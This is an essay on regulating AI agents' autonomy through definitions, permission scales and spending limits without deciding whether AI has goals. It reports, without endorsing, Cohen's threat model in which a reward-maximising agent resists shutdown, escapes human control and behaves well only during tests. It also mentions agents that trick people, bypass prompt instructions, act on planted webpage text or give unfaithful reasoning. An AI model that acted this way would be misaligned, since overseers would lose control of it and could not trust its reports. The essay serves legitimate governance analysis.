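# Writing legal limits on AI autonomy without settling whether AI has goals

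## What is in dispute when people ask whether an AI has goals?

An AI agent is software that runs on an AI model and takes actions such as sending messages, buying goods or running code, whereas a chatbot only produces text for a person to read. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Fluid Agency in AI Systems*, date the first agents able to carry out complex workflows to early 2025, and their examples include negotiating prices with suppliers and rerouting shipments to avoid political trouble. Lawmakers have begun to write rules on what an agent may do, whose permission it needs and which steps a person must approve. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether an AI system has goals and about what would settle the question.

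Suppose an office manager tells a purchasing agent to buy 20 chairs for under $3,000 and lets it use the company card. The agent searches suppliers' websites, compares prices and buys the chairs. Everyone agrees that the manager had a goal and that the agent received a task. The dispute is about whether the agent itself had the goal of getting the chairs, as a human buyer would, or only behaved as though it did, and whether it could have some other goal that nobody gave it. People who agree on every fact about the purchase still answer these questions differently.

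### What it takes to have a goal

Interpretationists hold that a system has a goal if treating it as having that goal predicts its behaviour well. The best-known version of this view is the philosopher Daniel Dennett's. His *True Believers* (1981) describes several methods of prediction, which he calls stances. An observer taking the physical stance applies the laws of physics to a thing's material make-up. An observer taking the design stance ignores the material and assumes that the thing will do what it was designed to do, which is how most people know when an alarm clock will ring. An observer taking the intentional stance treats the thing as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe given its situation and what it ought to want, and predicts that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants. Dennett claims that a system really does have beliefs and desires if the intentional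 stance yields a large number of reliable predictions about its behaviour. He applies the method to people and most animals, to a chess computer (it will not take your knight because it knows that it would later lose a rook) and, to a more limited extent, to a thermostat.

The case for interpretationism is that attributing beliefs and desires predicts behavior well and requires little knowledge. People routinely predict one another this way without inspecting anyone's brain. Likewise, if the office manager knows the purchasing agent's task, she can predict that it will pass over a $400 chair without knowing how the underlying model works. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024) extends the argument to language models, the text-trained systems on which such agents run. Models coin new names and use them to refer to things. The easiest explanation attributes beliefs,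 desires and intentions to the models, and for an interpretationist that is direct evidence that they have them.

Critics complain that the test is too easy, since even a thermostat passes it. Another worry, which bears on safety, is that a method that has predicted a system's behaviour in every situation so far may fail in a new one, and the observer cannot use the method to predict when.

Representationalists hold that a system has a goal only if one of its inner states represents an outcome and steers the system towards it. Dennett compares this kind of realism to asking whether a person has caught a particular virus, where an outsider can guess well but the answer depends on what is in the body. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) discuss both traditions in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* The conditions they consider for inner representation concern whether a state carries information about what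 it represents, affects what the system does, shares a structure with what it represents, or has acquired the function of representing it. They point out that a language model could meet all of these and still behave too erratically to count as having beliefs and desires, so the two views can disagree about the same system.

The best argument for looking inside an AI system is that its behaviour can mislead in both directions. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, note that an agent that keeps failing may have the goal but lack the skill, and that an agent with an unwanted goal may behave perfectly during a test because good behaviour serves that goal. But the inner state is hard to recognise. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, trained up to 1,000 small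 networks, each on one of two artificial tasks, and then trained a separate classifier to tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. They conclude that the same goal can take so many forms inside a network that no common feature identifies it. This is weak evidence against inspection in general, because the networks were very simple and the classifier was given only their weights, not data from running them.

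On the role-play view, a language model has no goals of its own, and talk of what it wants is shorthand for what the character it is playing wants. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) starts from the training objective, which is to predict what comes next in a text. Given a script in which a helpful assistant talks to a customer, a model trained this way continues the assistant's lines. The paper illustrates the view with the game of twenty questions. A person playing the game thinks of an object and sticks to it. A dialogue agent that is asked to reveal its object, and then made to generate that answer again, will sometimes name a different object that fits all its earlier answers equally well, because it never chose one. By analogy, the agent never settles on one character either, but maintains a range of characters consistent with the conversation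 so far. The paper calls the underlying model the simulator and says it is "role-play all the way down", with no goals of its own behind the characters.

The argument has gaps when applied to agents. Shanahan and colleagues discuss base models, which have had only their initial training on text. They say that the effect of later training, in which feedback rewards preferred answers, is unclear and may blur the line between simulator and character. Commercial systems go through such training. They also grant that an agent could write its chosen object into a hidden monologue, in which case the twenty-questions result would disappear, and many current models do reason in writing before they act. Nor do they think the view makes agents safe. An agent that is only playing a role can still trick a person into sending real money or spend a company's money carelessly.

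### Measuring goal-directedness

Researchers have tried to replace some of this argument with numbers. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as a model's propensity to use its resources and capabilities for a given goal, and they score it separately from skill:

$$\mathrm{GD} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[R_{\pi}] - \mathbb{E}[R_{\pi_0}]}{\max_{\pi_c^*}\mathbb{E}[R_{\pi_c^*}] - \mathbb{E}[R_{\pi_0}]}$$

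Here $\mathbb{E}[R_{\pi}]$ is the model's average result, $\mathbb{E}[R_{\pi_0}]$ is the average result of acting at random, and the remaining term is the best result a system with the same capabilities could achieve. A score of 1 means the model made full use of its capabilities, and 0 means it did no better than chance.

The experiments took place in a world of virtual blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm high. In one task, a model had to build the tallest two-block tower it could. Its measuring tool was noisy, so repeated readings improved its estimates. The experiments first tested how accurately each model estimated a block's height when that was its only task. The results were used to simulate how tall its towers should be, and this height was compared with the towers it built. If random stacking gives 15 cm, the model's measuring skill would support 18 cm, and its towers are 16.5 cm, the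 score is 0.5 because the model gained half of the possible extra height.

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. All eight took fewer readings per block when measuring was a step in a larger task than when it was the only task. Most fell short of full goal-directedness, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came so close that the researchers could not be sure they did. Telling a model to "really go for it" raised its performance without closing the gap. The models ranked in roughly the same order from task to task, which the researchers take as a sign that the score reflects the model and not just the task. The method still applies to current agents, but we can learn little about them from these scores, because the models are old and the researchers left out "thinking" models, which kept inventing the environment's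 replies.

Arghal and colleagues examined the internals as well as the behaviour of GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model, as it moved one step at a time towards a goal square on grids ranging from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares. On the smallest grids 97.3% of its moves lay on a best route, and on the largest 78.7%. Rotating or mirroring a grid made no significant difference. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. When the researchers removed the door but left the key, the model still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and three quarters of its wrong moves went towards it.

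The researchers trained a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to guess what stood on each square of the grid. It was right about 70% of the time. On average, 82.5% of the model's moves were best moves on this decoded map. Of the moves that were wrong on the real grid, 57.9% were right on the decoded one, which would fit a model that plans well from an inaccurate map. The real grid still accounted for the moves better than the decoded one did, which the researchers attributed to having reduced an imprecise position to a single square. They then tried to change the moves by overwriting the internal activity. Edits to a single layer, at the points where the probe had read the map, had no effect. Only edits to all layers at once, at other points in the text, had an effect. Whether the decoded map causes the moves remains open.

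The closest thing to a direct test of Dennett's idea concerns beliefs. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) asked a range of models 16 differently framed questions about each of 500 cases in each of three fields: screening patients for kidney disease, identifying the werewolf in the party game Werewolf, and forecasting social-science experiments. Some questions asked for a probability and others for a decision or a bet. A single number for each case, which they interpret as the model's degree of belief, was enough to predict the most capable models' answers to questions left out of the analysis, putting 80% to 95% of comparisons in the right order. Weaker models were much less predictable. Smolin and Wilder set aside the question of whether interpretationism is true. Many of their questions also specified the stakes, so the prompt supplied the model's preferences.

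All three camps can accept these figures. An interpretationist sees a model that anyone can predict by assuming it wants to reach the square, and treats the useless key as a weaker second desire or a lapse in rationality. A representationalist sees a state that a probe can read, but nobody has shown that this state steers the model, which the definition also requires, so the representationalist keeps looking for one that does. A defender of the role-play view sees the key as the best evidence in the set, because a model that has absorbed many descriptions of games reaches for keys as characters in games do. Arghal and colleagues suspect that an association of this kind, learned in training, competes with the task in the prompt.

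Rajcic and Søgaard argue that better experiments will not settle this dispute, because a goal-directedness score measures how well a formal model fits a system and reveals no hidden property of the system. Their example is a mouse in a maze, which may want this cheese or any cheese, cheese now or cheese later, or just an end to hunger. The purchasing agent raises the same problem. It may have aimed at 20 chairs, at 20 chairs for under $3,000, at seats for the staff or at a satisfied manager, and each aim predicts the same purchase. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) adds a reason why machines are harder to interpret than mice. An observer can safely guess that an animal is trying to feed, flee, fight or mate, and can infer its beliefs from what it does. With a language model, the observer often knows neither the goals nor the beliefs. Measurement can still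 be useful, and Rajcic and Søgaard do not claim otherwise. A buyer can use a score to learn that an agent cuts corners on long tasks, even if it is unclear what the score measures.

### An assigned task and a goal of the system's own

Nearly everything in these experiments concerns an assigned task, meaning what a person or organisation has told the system to achieve. Everitt and colleagues say they tested models only on the goal in the prompt, not on any goal that training might have left behind. Philosophers like to cite another case in which the goal was assigned. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) discusses a language agent whose starting description, written by a person, included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. The agent's later behaviour is hard to explain without mentioning the party, which is a good argument for saying that it had a goal.

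A goal of the system's own would be an outcome it is disposed to bring about whether or not anyone assigned it. One way to tell such a goal from an assigned one is to ask what the system would still pursue if the assignment were cancelled. The purchasing agent may have opened an account with a supplier to get the chairs, just as the model in the grid fetched a key to pass a locked door. If the manager cancelled the order, the agent would have no further use for the account. Mukherjee and Chang draw a similar line for research agents, which choose their own sources and structure while the human user sets the purpose of the research. They contrast these agents with hypothetical systems that pursue an agenda of their own.

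Training can blur the line between an AI's own goals and the goals it is given. Suppose the purchasing agent favours one supplier in office after office, even when another sells the same chair for less, though no manager asked it to. Perhaps the supplier's name appeared often in the training text, or perhaps the developer rewarded quick purchases and this supplier has the quickest checkout. Everitt and colleagues mention a similar possibility, that developers may have trained models to keep answers short and finish on time, which could conflict with careful measuring. An interpretationist can call such a habit a goal as soon as it predicts purchases, a representationalist will wait for evidence from inside the system, and on the role-play view it is a pattern in the text. Common definitions of an agent do not help. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) lists goal-directed behaviour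 among the marks of an agent and describes it as the ability to form, understand and achieve objectives, which covers both having one's own aims and carrying out someone else's.

### Where goals can enter a law

A law has to take a side in this dispute only if its wording, the proof that someone broke it, or the reason for adopting it depends on whether an AI has goals.

A rule's wording is the easiest part to check. A rule that forbids an agent "to pursue goals other than its user's" covers nothing if the role-play view is right and a great deal if Dennett is right. A $3,000 limit on what the agent may charge to the card means the same to everyone. A rule can safely mention the manager's goal, because a person's instruction is on record.

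Proof is less obvious, since a rule can avoid the word "goal" and still require a finding about one. Suppose the card refuses any single payment above $3,000, the cheapest suitable chairs cost $170, and the agent places two orders of ten at $1,700 each. If the rule caps total spending, the card statement proves the breach. If the rule forbids an agent to evade a spending limit, somebody has to establish that it split the order to get round the limit, and not because the supplier kept ten chairs in each of two warehouses. (Laws that ask what a human defendant intended raise a difficulty of their own when no human intended the result.)

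Legislators may support a rule because they believe AI can have goals, even when neither the rule's wording nor the proof needed to enforce it depends on that belief. One legislator votes for the $3,000 cap because she fears that agents will acquire aims and use the money to further them. Her colleague thinks that idea is confused, but votes for the same cap because agents misread prices, which could lead to a large bill on a card without a limit. They may well disagree later about how low the cap should be.

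## How do laws and guidelines say what an AI agent is?

A legislator who wants to cap what AI agents may spend must first define which programs count as agents, and the industry has no settled definition. Lassiter and Bent quote OpenAI, which defines agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", and Anthropic, which uses the word for systems in which a language model directs its own process and tool use. Software that books flights by a fixed procedure fits OpenAI's definition but not Anthropic's.

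Several official definitions use the word "goal" or "objective", which could mean either a task assigned to the system or a state inside it. Asking what an inspector would have to examine to apply a definition helps show which meaning it has.

### Programs that can commit their users to a contract

The National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws' *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), a model law for US states, defines an "electronic agent" as a computer program or other automated means that someone uses "independently to initiate an action or respond to electronic records", wholly or partly "without review or action by an individual". The definition is still in force. Every state except New York has enacted the act, according to the law firm Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, and the Michigan Legislature's *MCL 450.832* repeats the definition word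 for word.

The definition does not use the words "goal" or "objective". "Independently" describes how people use the program, and an inspector can check it by finding out whether anyone looks at an order before it goes out. The drafters give the example of a carmaker whose computer orders parts when incoming data fall within programmed limits. The deal is automated on both sides if the supplier's computer confirms the order and processes the shipment, but only on the carmaker's side if a clerk at the supplier reviews the order.

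The drafters explain in their preface that the actions of such programs bind the people who use them, whether or not a human reviewed the transaction. An office manager whose purchasing agent orders 20 chairs therefore cannot refuse to pay on the ground that she never saw the order. The Act is meant to do little more than give electronic contracts the same force as paper ones, and it leaves most questions about mistakes to existing law. A manager who receives 200 chairs instead would have to rely mainly on the ordinary rules about mistaken contracts.

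In the official comments, the drafters do make a claim about minds. They write that an electronic agent is a tool, and that whoever employs a tool is responsible for the results because the tool has no "independent volition". An interpretationist might well dispute that a modern agent lacks volition. The drafters themselves thought that programs might one day learn from experience and rewrite their own instructions, and they expected courts to interpret the definition to recognise those new abilities. They did not say whether a program with volition would still bind its user.

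The rule does not need this justification. Employers are responsible for much of what their employees do at work, even though employees have volition. A lawmaker who believes that agents have goals can defend the same rule by arguing that the user chose the agent, profits from it and can switch it off.

### "Explicit or implicit objectives" in the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act does not define an agent. Its basic category is the "AI system", which Article 3(1) defines as a machine-based system that operates with varying levels of autonomy and may adapt after deployment. Such a system infers from its input, for "explicit or implicit objectives", how to generate outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions that can influence physical or virtual environments.

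The European Commission's first draft, in April 2021, referred to "human-defined objectives". The final text dropped "human-defined", which seems to allow for goals that belong to the system. In its February 2025 guidelines on the definition, the Commission distinguishes explicit from implicit objectives. An explicit objective is one that the developer encodes directly, such as a cost function that the system must minimise. An implicit objective is unstated, but an observer can deduce it from the system's behaviour or built-in assumptions, and it may come from the training data. The Commission also separates a system's objectives from its intended purpose, which is the use the provider supplies it for. The purchasing agent's intended purpose is office buying, while its objective might be to complete orders quickly.

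The Commission's account of implicit objectives resembles Dennett's test, since both rely on what an observer can infer from behaviour. The account could also cover a goal of the system's own, such as an unexplained preference for one supplier. A representationalist could object that behaviour is poor evidence of an objective, but the objection would rarely change the outcome of a case. This is because developers train nearly every modern system to score well on some measure, which gives it an explicit objective regardless of any implicit ones.

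The word "infers" excludes far more programs. The Act's preamble leaves out systems that only carry out rules written entirely by people. An inspector therefore needs to know how the developer made the program and can find out from the code and the training records.

The Commission has since addressed agents directly, but in little detail. The law firm ECIJA, in *European Commission confirms that AI brokers are subject to RIA* (2026), reports that the Commission updated its FAQ to confirm that the Act fully covers agents, even though it does not define them. The reasoning is that an agent typically contains at least one general-purpose AI model and an interface, which together make it an AI system.

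Agents can also affect how the law treats their underlying models. In the European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within AI Act*, officials explain that a model's autonomy or use of tools can determine whether they designate it as posing systemic risk, which brings additional duties to manage risk. They describe their views on agents as preliminary. The Commission has also invited bids for technical work on evaluating the safety and security of agents.

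The Commission's transparency guidelines of July 2026 use a more practical test. According to InfoCom's Greek-language report *Η Κομισιόν εκδίδει οδηγίες για τις υποχρεώσεις διαφάνειας της ΤΝ* (2026), people must be told that they are dealing with AI when a system has direct, two-way communication with them, unless this is obvious. The examples include agents, but the duty does not cover systems that run in the background or communicate only with other machines. If the purchasing agent emails a saleswoman to negotiate the price, she must be told from the start that she is not writing to a person. If it places the same order through the supplier's ordering software, nobody needs to be told. The duty depends on whether the agent is communicating with a person, which can be checked in the email log.

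### Singapore's framework for agents

Singapore has written guidance specifically for AI agents. Its digital development ministry, MDDI, announced it in January 2026 in *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), calling it the first comprehensive guide of its kind in the world. IMDA, the country's media and technology regulator, wrote the guidance and revised it in May and June after comments from more than 60 companies.

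IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) acknowledges that there is no consensus on what an agent is, but it describes some common features. Agents usually plan, decide and act with some independence, over several steps, "to achieve a user-defined goal". Since the user defines the goal, "goal" here means an assigned task. The framework focuses on agents built on generative models, which produce content such as text or images, and notes that other software agents follow fixed rules.

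IMDA separates an agent's action-space from its autonomy. The action-space is the range of actions the agent's tools and permissions allow. Autonomy is the degree to which the agent can decide how to reach its goal, which depends on its instructions and on how closely people are involved. For example, one coding agent may be able to browse the web and change any file, but only with a person's approval at each step. Another may be able to search and read every file without asking, but not change anything. Under IMDA's definitions, the first would have the larger action-space and the second would have more autonomy. A company can assess both properties from the tool settings, instructions and approval rules, without a theory of what the agent wants.

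The framework's risk factors work in the same way. Five of them concern how much damage a failure would do:

- how much error the field tolerates
- whether the agent can reach sensitive data
- whether it can reach outside systems
- how much it can change
- whether anyone can undo what it does

Another five concern how likely a failure is: the agent's autonomy, the complexity of the task, its exposure to outside systems, reliance on an outside supplier, and the complexity of the whole system, which grows when several agents interact. The purchasing agent scores badly on several of these. Its purchases are contracts, which are harder to undo than a calendar meeting. It reads suppliers' websites, where somebody could plant text that the agent mistakes for an instruction.

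IMDA classifies harms by what the agent did. An unauthorised action is one outside the agent's permitted scope or authority. Biased actions include biased selection of vendors in procurement, which the three camps in the dispute about goals would describe differently. Under the framework, a purchasing agent that keeps favouring one supplier for no good reason has a bias, and the company should correct it whether or not the agent "wants" that supplier to win.

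IMDA recommends limiting each agent's tools and data to what its task requires. Permissions should generally expire, and the agent should not be able to pass them on. As a rule of thumb, nobody should be able to give an agent more access than they have themselves. A company can limit an agent's autonomy by writing a procedure for it to follow instead of letting it plan every step. The company should also be able to take a faulty agent offline, and should run high-risk tasks, such as executing code, in an isolated environment.

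IMDA prefers limits enforced by software over instructions in a prompt, which an agent may bypass or "forget". Its example is a payroll agent at Terminal 3, a Hong Kong company that provides secure data processing. Before each monthly run, the human resources director issues a digital credential that lists the records the agent may use and the most it may transfer. Separate hardware checks each action against the credential and blocks anything outside it, whether the cause is a reasoning error or a malicious prompt. The same check would apply to an action that arose from the agent's own goal. Terminal 3 has a commercial interest in this design, and the case study gives no figures for how well it works.

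Dayos, another company in the framework, decided how much freedom to give its IT support agent by scoring each type of request on how much harm a mistake would cause, whether someone could reverse it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent handles 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer. For another 30%, it proposes a solution and waits for an engineer's approval. It does not work on the remaining 10%.

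The mental states that matter in the framework are mostly human. IMDA recommends safeguards that detect actions inconsistent with the user's intent, so a reviewer may have to work out what the office manager meant by "chairs". That can be difficult, but courts have long experience of interpreting people's instructions. IMDA also suggests logging the agent's plan and reasoning, but warns that the reasoning a model writes out may not faithfully explain its actions.

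The framework is not binding. The ministry presents it as guidance, and the lawyers at CMS call it a best-practice guide in *Singapore Issues Global First Agentic AI Model Governance Framework at Davos*. This makes its loose definition tolerable, because a company that is unsure whether its software has "some degree" of independent planning can follow the advice anyway and lose little. A law with fines would need a more precise definition.

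### A definition that depends on planning towards a goal

Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024), including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, propose regulating AI systems based on their ability to plan. In *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, published in *Science*, they argue that developers should not be allowed to build sufficiently capable "long-term planning agents" and that governments should strictly control the resources needed to build them. They also propose mandatory reporting.

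The paper defines a long-term planning agent as an algorithm "designed to produce plans". The agent prefers one plan to another if it expects the first to do more for "a given goal" in the long run. The podcast host Jakub Kraus read out this definition when he interviewed Michael Cohen, the paper's first author, in September 2024. Cohen's main example is an agent trained by reinforcement learning, in which a developer rewards a program for good results and adjusts it to earn more reward.

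Cohen defends the ban by arguing that very advanced agents of this kind will be good at maximising reward, and that maximising reward requires removing threats to it, including people who could switch the agent off. He concludes that such an agent would probably try to escape human control if it could. In his view, testing would not solve the problem, because giving an agent a real chance to escape is too dangerous, and an agent that recognises a fake one has a reason to behave well until the test is over. Cohen accepts that some long-term planning agents would be harmless, or even "magnificent", but says nobody yet knows how to build them reliably.

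The phrase "given goal" suggests an assigned task, but "prefers" and "expects" are harder to apply because they describe how the algorithm chooses. If a chess program scores possible lines of play, an inspector can read the code that ranks them. A language model has no such code, and any ranking of plans would be hidden in billions of numbers adjusted in training. The three camps in the dispute about goals would disagree about what the inspector should look for instead.

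A regulator could avoid this by relying on the word "designed" and inspecting whether the developer trained the system with rewards that depended on results over a long period. Cohen has proposed a design that shows how much the period matters. An agent works in a sealed room with one person, and its rewards depend only on what happens before the person presses a button to open the door. The agent may understand the outside world well, but its training gives it no reason to influence it. An inspector could confirm this from the design of the room and the reward rules.

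Commercial language models are harder to classify. In 2024 Cohen called them an "unholy hybrid", because developers first train them to imitate human text and then adjust them with reinforcement learning. He considered them technically reinforcement learners, though weak ones. Since then developers have come to rely much more on reinforcement learning, which makes the models even harder to classify. Cohen would exempt systems that purely imitate people, since he expects them to act no more competently than the people they copy, but few agents on the market would qualify.

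When Kraus asked how a regulator could draw the boundary in practice, Cohen proposed listing dangerous capabilities that would show an agent could escape control, and estimating the resources and type of training needed to build such an agent. He did not suggest looking for goals. The amount of computing used in training could serve as a rough threshold, but he mentioned both 10 to the 20-something and 10 to the 30-something operations, so the figure was far from settled. He accepted that the rule would stop some harmless systems.

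With these substitutes, people who disagree about machine goals could apply the rule. Many of them would still reject its justification for singling out long-term planners, which rests on the claim that these systems will seek to protect their reward. Cohen notes that people do not generally behave like this. Many would refuse to enter a machine that gave them any experiences they liked, and he says that we do not understand the brain well enough to know why. A critic can ask why training with rewards should make an AI system more single-minded than a person. Cohen answers that reinforcement learning is meant to make an agent choose the actions that bring the most reward, and that better algorithms will do this more completely.

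Osogami's later *Position: AI agents should be regulated based on autonomous action sequences* (2025) relies even less on an agent's inner states. It shares the concern about catastrophic risk but would regulate agents by how much they do without human involvement, measured by the sequences of actions they carry out. Osogami considers training compute an insufficient proxy for risk because much of an agent's ability can come from computation while it runs. An inspector can observe a sequence of actions directly, although a short sequence may do far more harm than a long one.

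### Testing the definitions on three programs

Suppose we have a thermostat that turns on the heating below 19°C, a trading program that buys a tonne of copper whenever the price falls below a figure a trader has typed in, and a purchasing agent that runs on a language model.

| Definition | Thermostat | Copper-trading program | Purchasing agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Electronic agent" (US model act) | Covered, but with no legal effect unless it makes a contract | Covered | Covered |
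| "AI system" (EU) | Not covered | Not covered, though a version that learned from past prices generally would be | Covered |
| Agent (Singapore) | Not covered | Outside the framework's focus | Covered |
| Long-term planning agent | Not covered | Not covered, though a version trained to maximise profit over a year could be | Depends on its training |

Whether a definition is too broad depends on what the law does to the things it covers. The US act's definition of an agent covers a thermostat, but this has no effect on the owner until the device makes a contract. If the thermostat starts to order heating oil, the seller needs to know that the owner must pay, and the broad definition gives the right result. A licensing law with the same definition would require a licence for every thermostat in the country.

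The EU definition covers a chatbot that takes no actions but leaves out a copper-trading program that could spend millions overnight. That scope is reasonable in a general law about AI, but a spending cap tied to the definition would not apply to the trading program. Singapore's guidance would not cover the program either, even if the program had learned from past prices, because IMDA focuses on generative models.

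The long-term planning definition can include weak programs and miss harmful ones. A modest program that learned to maximise a year's trading profit meets the definition, and is outside the ban only because the ban also requires an agent to be "sufficiently capable". A purchasing agent that empties the company's account in ten minutes may not meet the definition, because it may never have planned beyond those ten minutes.

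For a spending cap, the legislator could avoid most of these problems by borrowing only the US act's test of human review and adding a dollar threshold. Her rule would apply to any program that can commit its user to more than $3,000 without a person reviewing the order. It would cover the copper trader and any purchasing agent with a high enough card limit, but not the thermostat. It would also cover payroll software, so she would have to write an exception for that.

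## How can degrees of autonomy be measured without mentioning goals?

A spending rule based on whether a person reviewed the order separates agents into only two groups, but offices supervise them to varying degrees. One manager picks the chairs herself and lets the agent fill in the order form. Another approves a finished basket, and a third person learns about the purchase only on delivery. A legislator who wants stricter duties for agents that buy unsupervised than for agents that fill in forms needs a scale. Several researchers have built one based on what people do while the agent works, without referring to the agent's goals.

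### Five roles for the user

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without its user's involvement. They name their five levels after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. They illustrate the scale with an agent that researches the economic impact of generative AI, keeping its model, tools and surroundings the same so that only the division of work between user and agent changes. The rows below apply the scale to the purchasing agent, which has the same model, company card and instruction to buy 20 chairs for under $3,000 in every row.

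| User's role | How the purchase goes | Control the user must have |
|---|---|---|
| Operator (level 1) | The manager decides where to look and what to compare. The agent summarises a supplier's page when she asks and may suggest a search, but does nothing until she agrees. | She plans the work and starts or approves each action. |
| Collaborator (level 2) | The agent drafts a plan and she edits it. She tries chairs in a showroom while the agent compares delivery terms, and she can take over the order form at any moment. | Control can pass in both directions, and both can see the progress so far. |
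| Consultant (level 3) | The agent plans and does most of the work. It asks her whether the staff need armrests. She can request changes to the basket but cannot edit it herself. | She has a way to give detailed feedback, beyond yes or no. |
| Approver (level 4) | The agent chooses the chairs and fills the basket. It stops only for the payment, or when a website asks for a password it lacks. | The agent seeks approval for consequential actions, and she can set the conditions. |
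| Observer (level 5) | The agent buys the chairs. She can read the log. | She has an emergency off-switch. |

Moving from the consultant level to the approver level shifts choices from the user to the agent. In Feng and colleagues' example, an agent at the consultant level asks the user what she wants from a report, whereas one at the approver level picks a format and asks her to confirm it. A manager who sees a finished basket of grey chairs may never consider whether she wanted blue ones. At the observer level she cannot redirect the agent at all. Feng and colleagues accept that the risks of this level may outweigh the benefits in most cases. They see a case for it when the material is so complex that human intervention would make the result worse, or when the agent works in a closed environment and cannot affect the outside world, but neither condition applies to buying chairs.

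An inspector can place an agent in this table without taking a view on machine goals. The inspector can check whether the payment waits for the manager's click, and an interpretationist, a representationalist and a defender of the role-play view would all record the same answer.

Feng and colleagues distinguish autonomy from agency, which they define as the capacity to form an intention for an action and carry it out. That definition nearly brings back the dispute about goals, because an inspector would have to settle whether a language model can intend anything before she could say how much agency it had. In a footnote, they acknowledge that some people will argue that artificial agents cannot form true intentions, so they use "intention" broadly to mean an impetus for action.

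That reading is so broad that a drop in temperature would count as a thermostat's intention. But the breadth is harmless, because they don't use intention to sort agents. In their examples, agency rises and falls with an agent's tools, much as the action-space does in Singapore's framework. A legislator could delete "intention" without changing how agents are sorted. Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, come close to dropping the word. They adopt the five autonomy levels, but in practice they measure agency by what a system can perceive and affect.

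### What an agent can do and what it may do

Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design decision that developers can make separately from how capable the system is. A very capable agent has low autonomy if it must consult its user before each action, and a weak agent can have high autonomy on simple, well-defined tasks. This matters for legislation because an approval step stays in place as capability rises with each new model.

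Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), who work at ExxonMobil, turn the distinction into a company procedure in *Separating Capability from Permission*. They compare agents with employees, who may be able to do a job alone but still need a signature. Reviewers rate each system twice, once for capability and once for allowed autonomy. Capability runs from C1, a model that returns a result when called, to C5, a system that could run a whole operation. Allowed autonomy runs from A1, where people do the work and call on the agent for single tasks, to A5, where the organisation sets policies and the agent decides everything within them. The capability rating sets the highest autonomy level that reviewers may consider. They start there and move down one level at a time until the risk is acceptable. If the risk is still too high at A1, the team has to redesign the system.

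Zheng and colleagues describe two systems in use. One finds and repairs gaps in drilling-sensor data. It could do this without step-by-step supervision (C4), but the company requires a person to supervise it and approve consequential repairs (A3), because an unsupervised repair can corrupt other systems that rely on the data. The other answers engineers' questions using about 20,000 field reports a year. It can carry out tasks under supervision (C3), but the company allows it only to give advice (A2), because nobody can undo a wrong choice of equipment once the equipment is down a well.

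The permission scale also applies to office work. A purchasing agent that can plan and complete a purchase from a one-line instruction is probably a C4, and a cautious company would allow it A3, with a person approving the payment. The company sets the permitted level according to its tolerance for mistakes, without considering what the agent wants.

Two deployments at one company show that the method can be used, but not that its ratings are reliable. Zheng and colleagues say that different reviewers should give similar systems the same level, but they leave the study of how much reviewers' judgements vary to future work. The method also limits a system's autonomy according to its capability, which causes trouble for simple programs. The copper-trading program from the previous section only compares a price with a figure, so it would rate C1 at best. A C1 system may have at most A1 autonomy,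 which means it acts only when a person calls on it, yet the program trades all night with nobody watching. Zheng and colleagues do say that a less capable system may have more freedom within a tight scope, but the ceilings they set don't allow this.

Safin and Balta, researchers at the Bavarian institute fortiss, add a scale for how far an agent's actions reach. The lowest level covers agents that only work on text someone gives them. The next levels cover agents with safe local tools, then agents that can read outside sources, then agents that can make changes that are easy to reverse, such as saving a draft. The highest level covers agents whose actions are hard to undo, such as final submissions and payments. Safin and Balta treat reversibility as a property of the action, so a manager's approval does not make a payment easier to recover.

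They argue that the more autonomy an agent has, the less reach it should have. When an agent acts alone, people catch fewer of its mistakes, so it should be able to do less that is hard to undo. They sketch this relationship as a set of curves but do not claim a formula. This tradeoff gives the developer of the purchasing agent two sensible designs. The agent may pay if the manager approves each payment, or it may work unsupervised if it only fills baskets and someone else pays.

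### The case against full autonomy

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, measure how much control a model has over how a program runs. On the lowest of their five levels, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. On the second, the model chooses between two branches. On the third, it selects functions and their inputs, and on the fourth, it decides which steps to take and when to stop. On the fifth, it writes new code and runs it. They call only this level "fully autonomous", and they want developers not to build systems that can write and run code beyond predefined constraints.

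Mitchell and colleagues base their argument on risks to people. They collected claims about agents from product marketing, industry surveys, case studies and news articles, sorted them under values such as accuracy, privacy and safety, and judged how handing over control affects each value. Privacy, safety and security get worse as autonomy increases. Efficiency and assistance can improve, though errors may cancel the gain. They find no clear benefit that only full autonomy provides, and conclude that systems which keep some human control offer a better balance of benefits and risks.

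The analysis is a reasoned judgement about kinds of harm and gives no measured accident rates for each step. Its historical example is a false alarm in which computers reported more than 2,000 incoming Soviet missiles, and people caught the error by checking other warning systems. This is a good reason to keep people involved, but because the example concerns a warning system, it is weak evidence about whether the danger begins when a model writes code.

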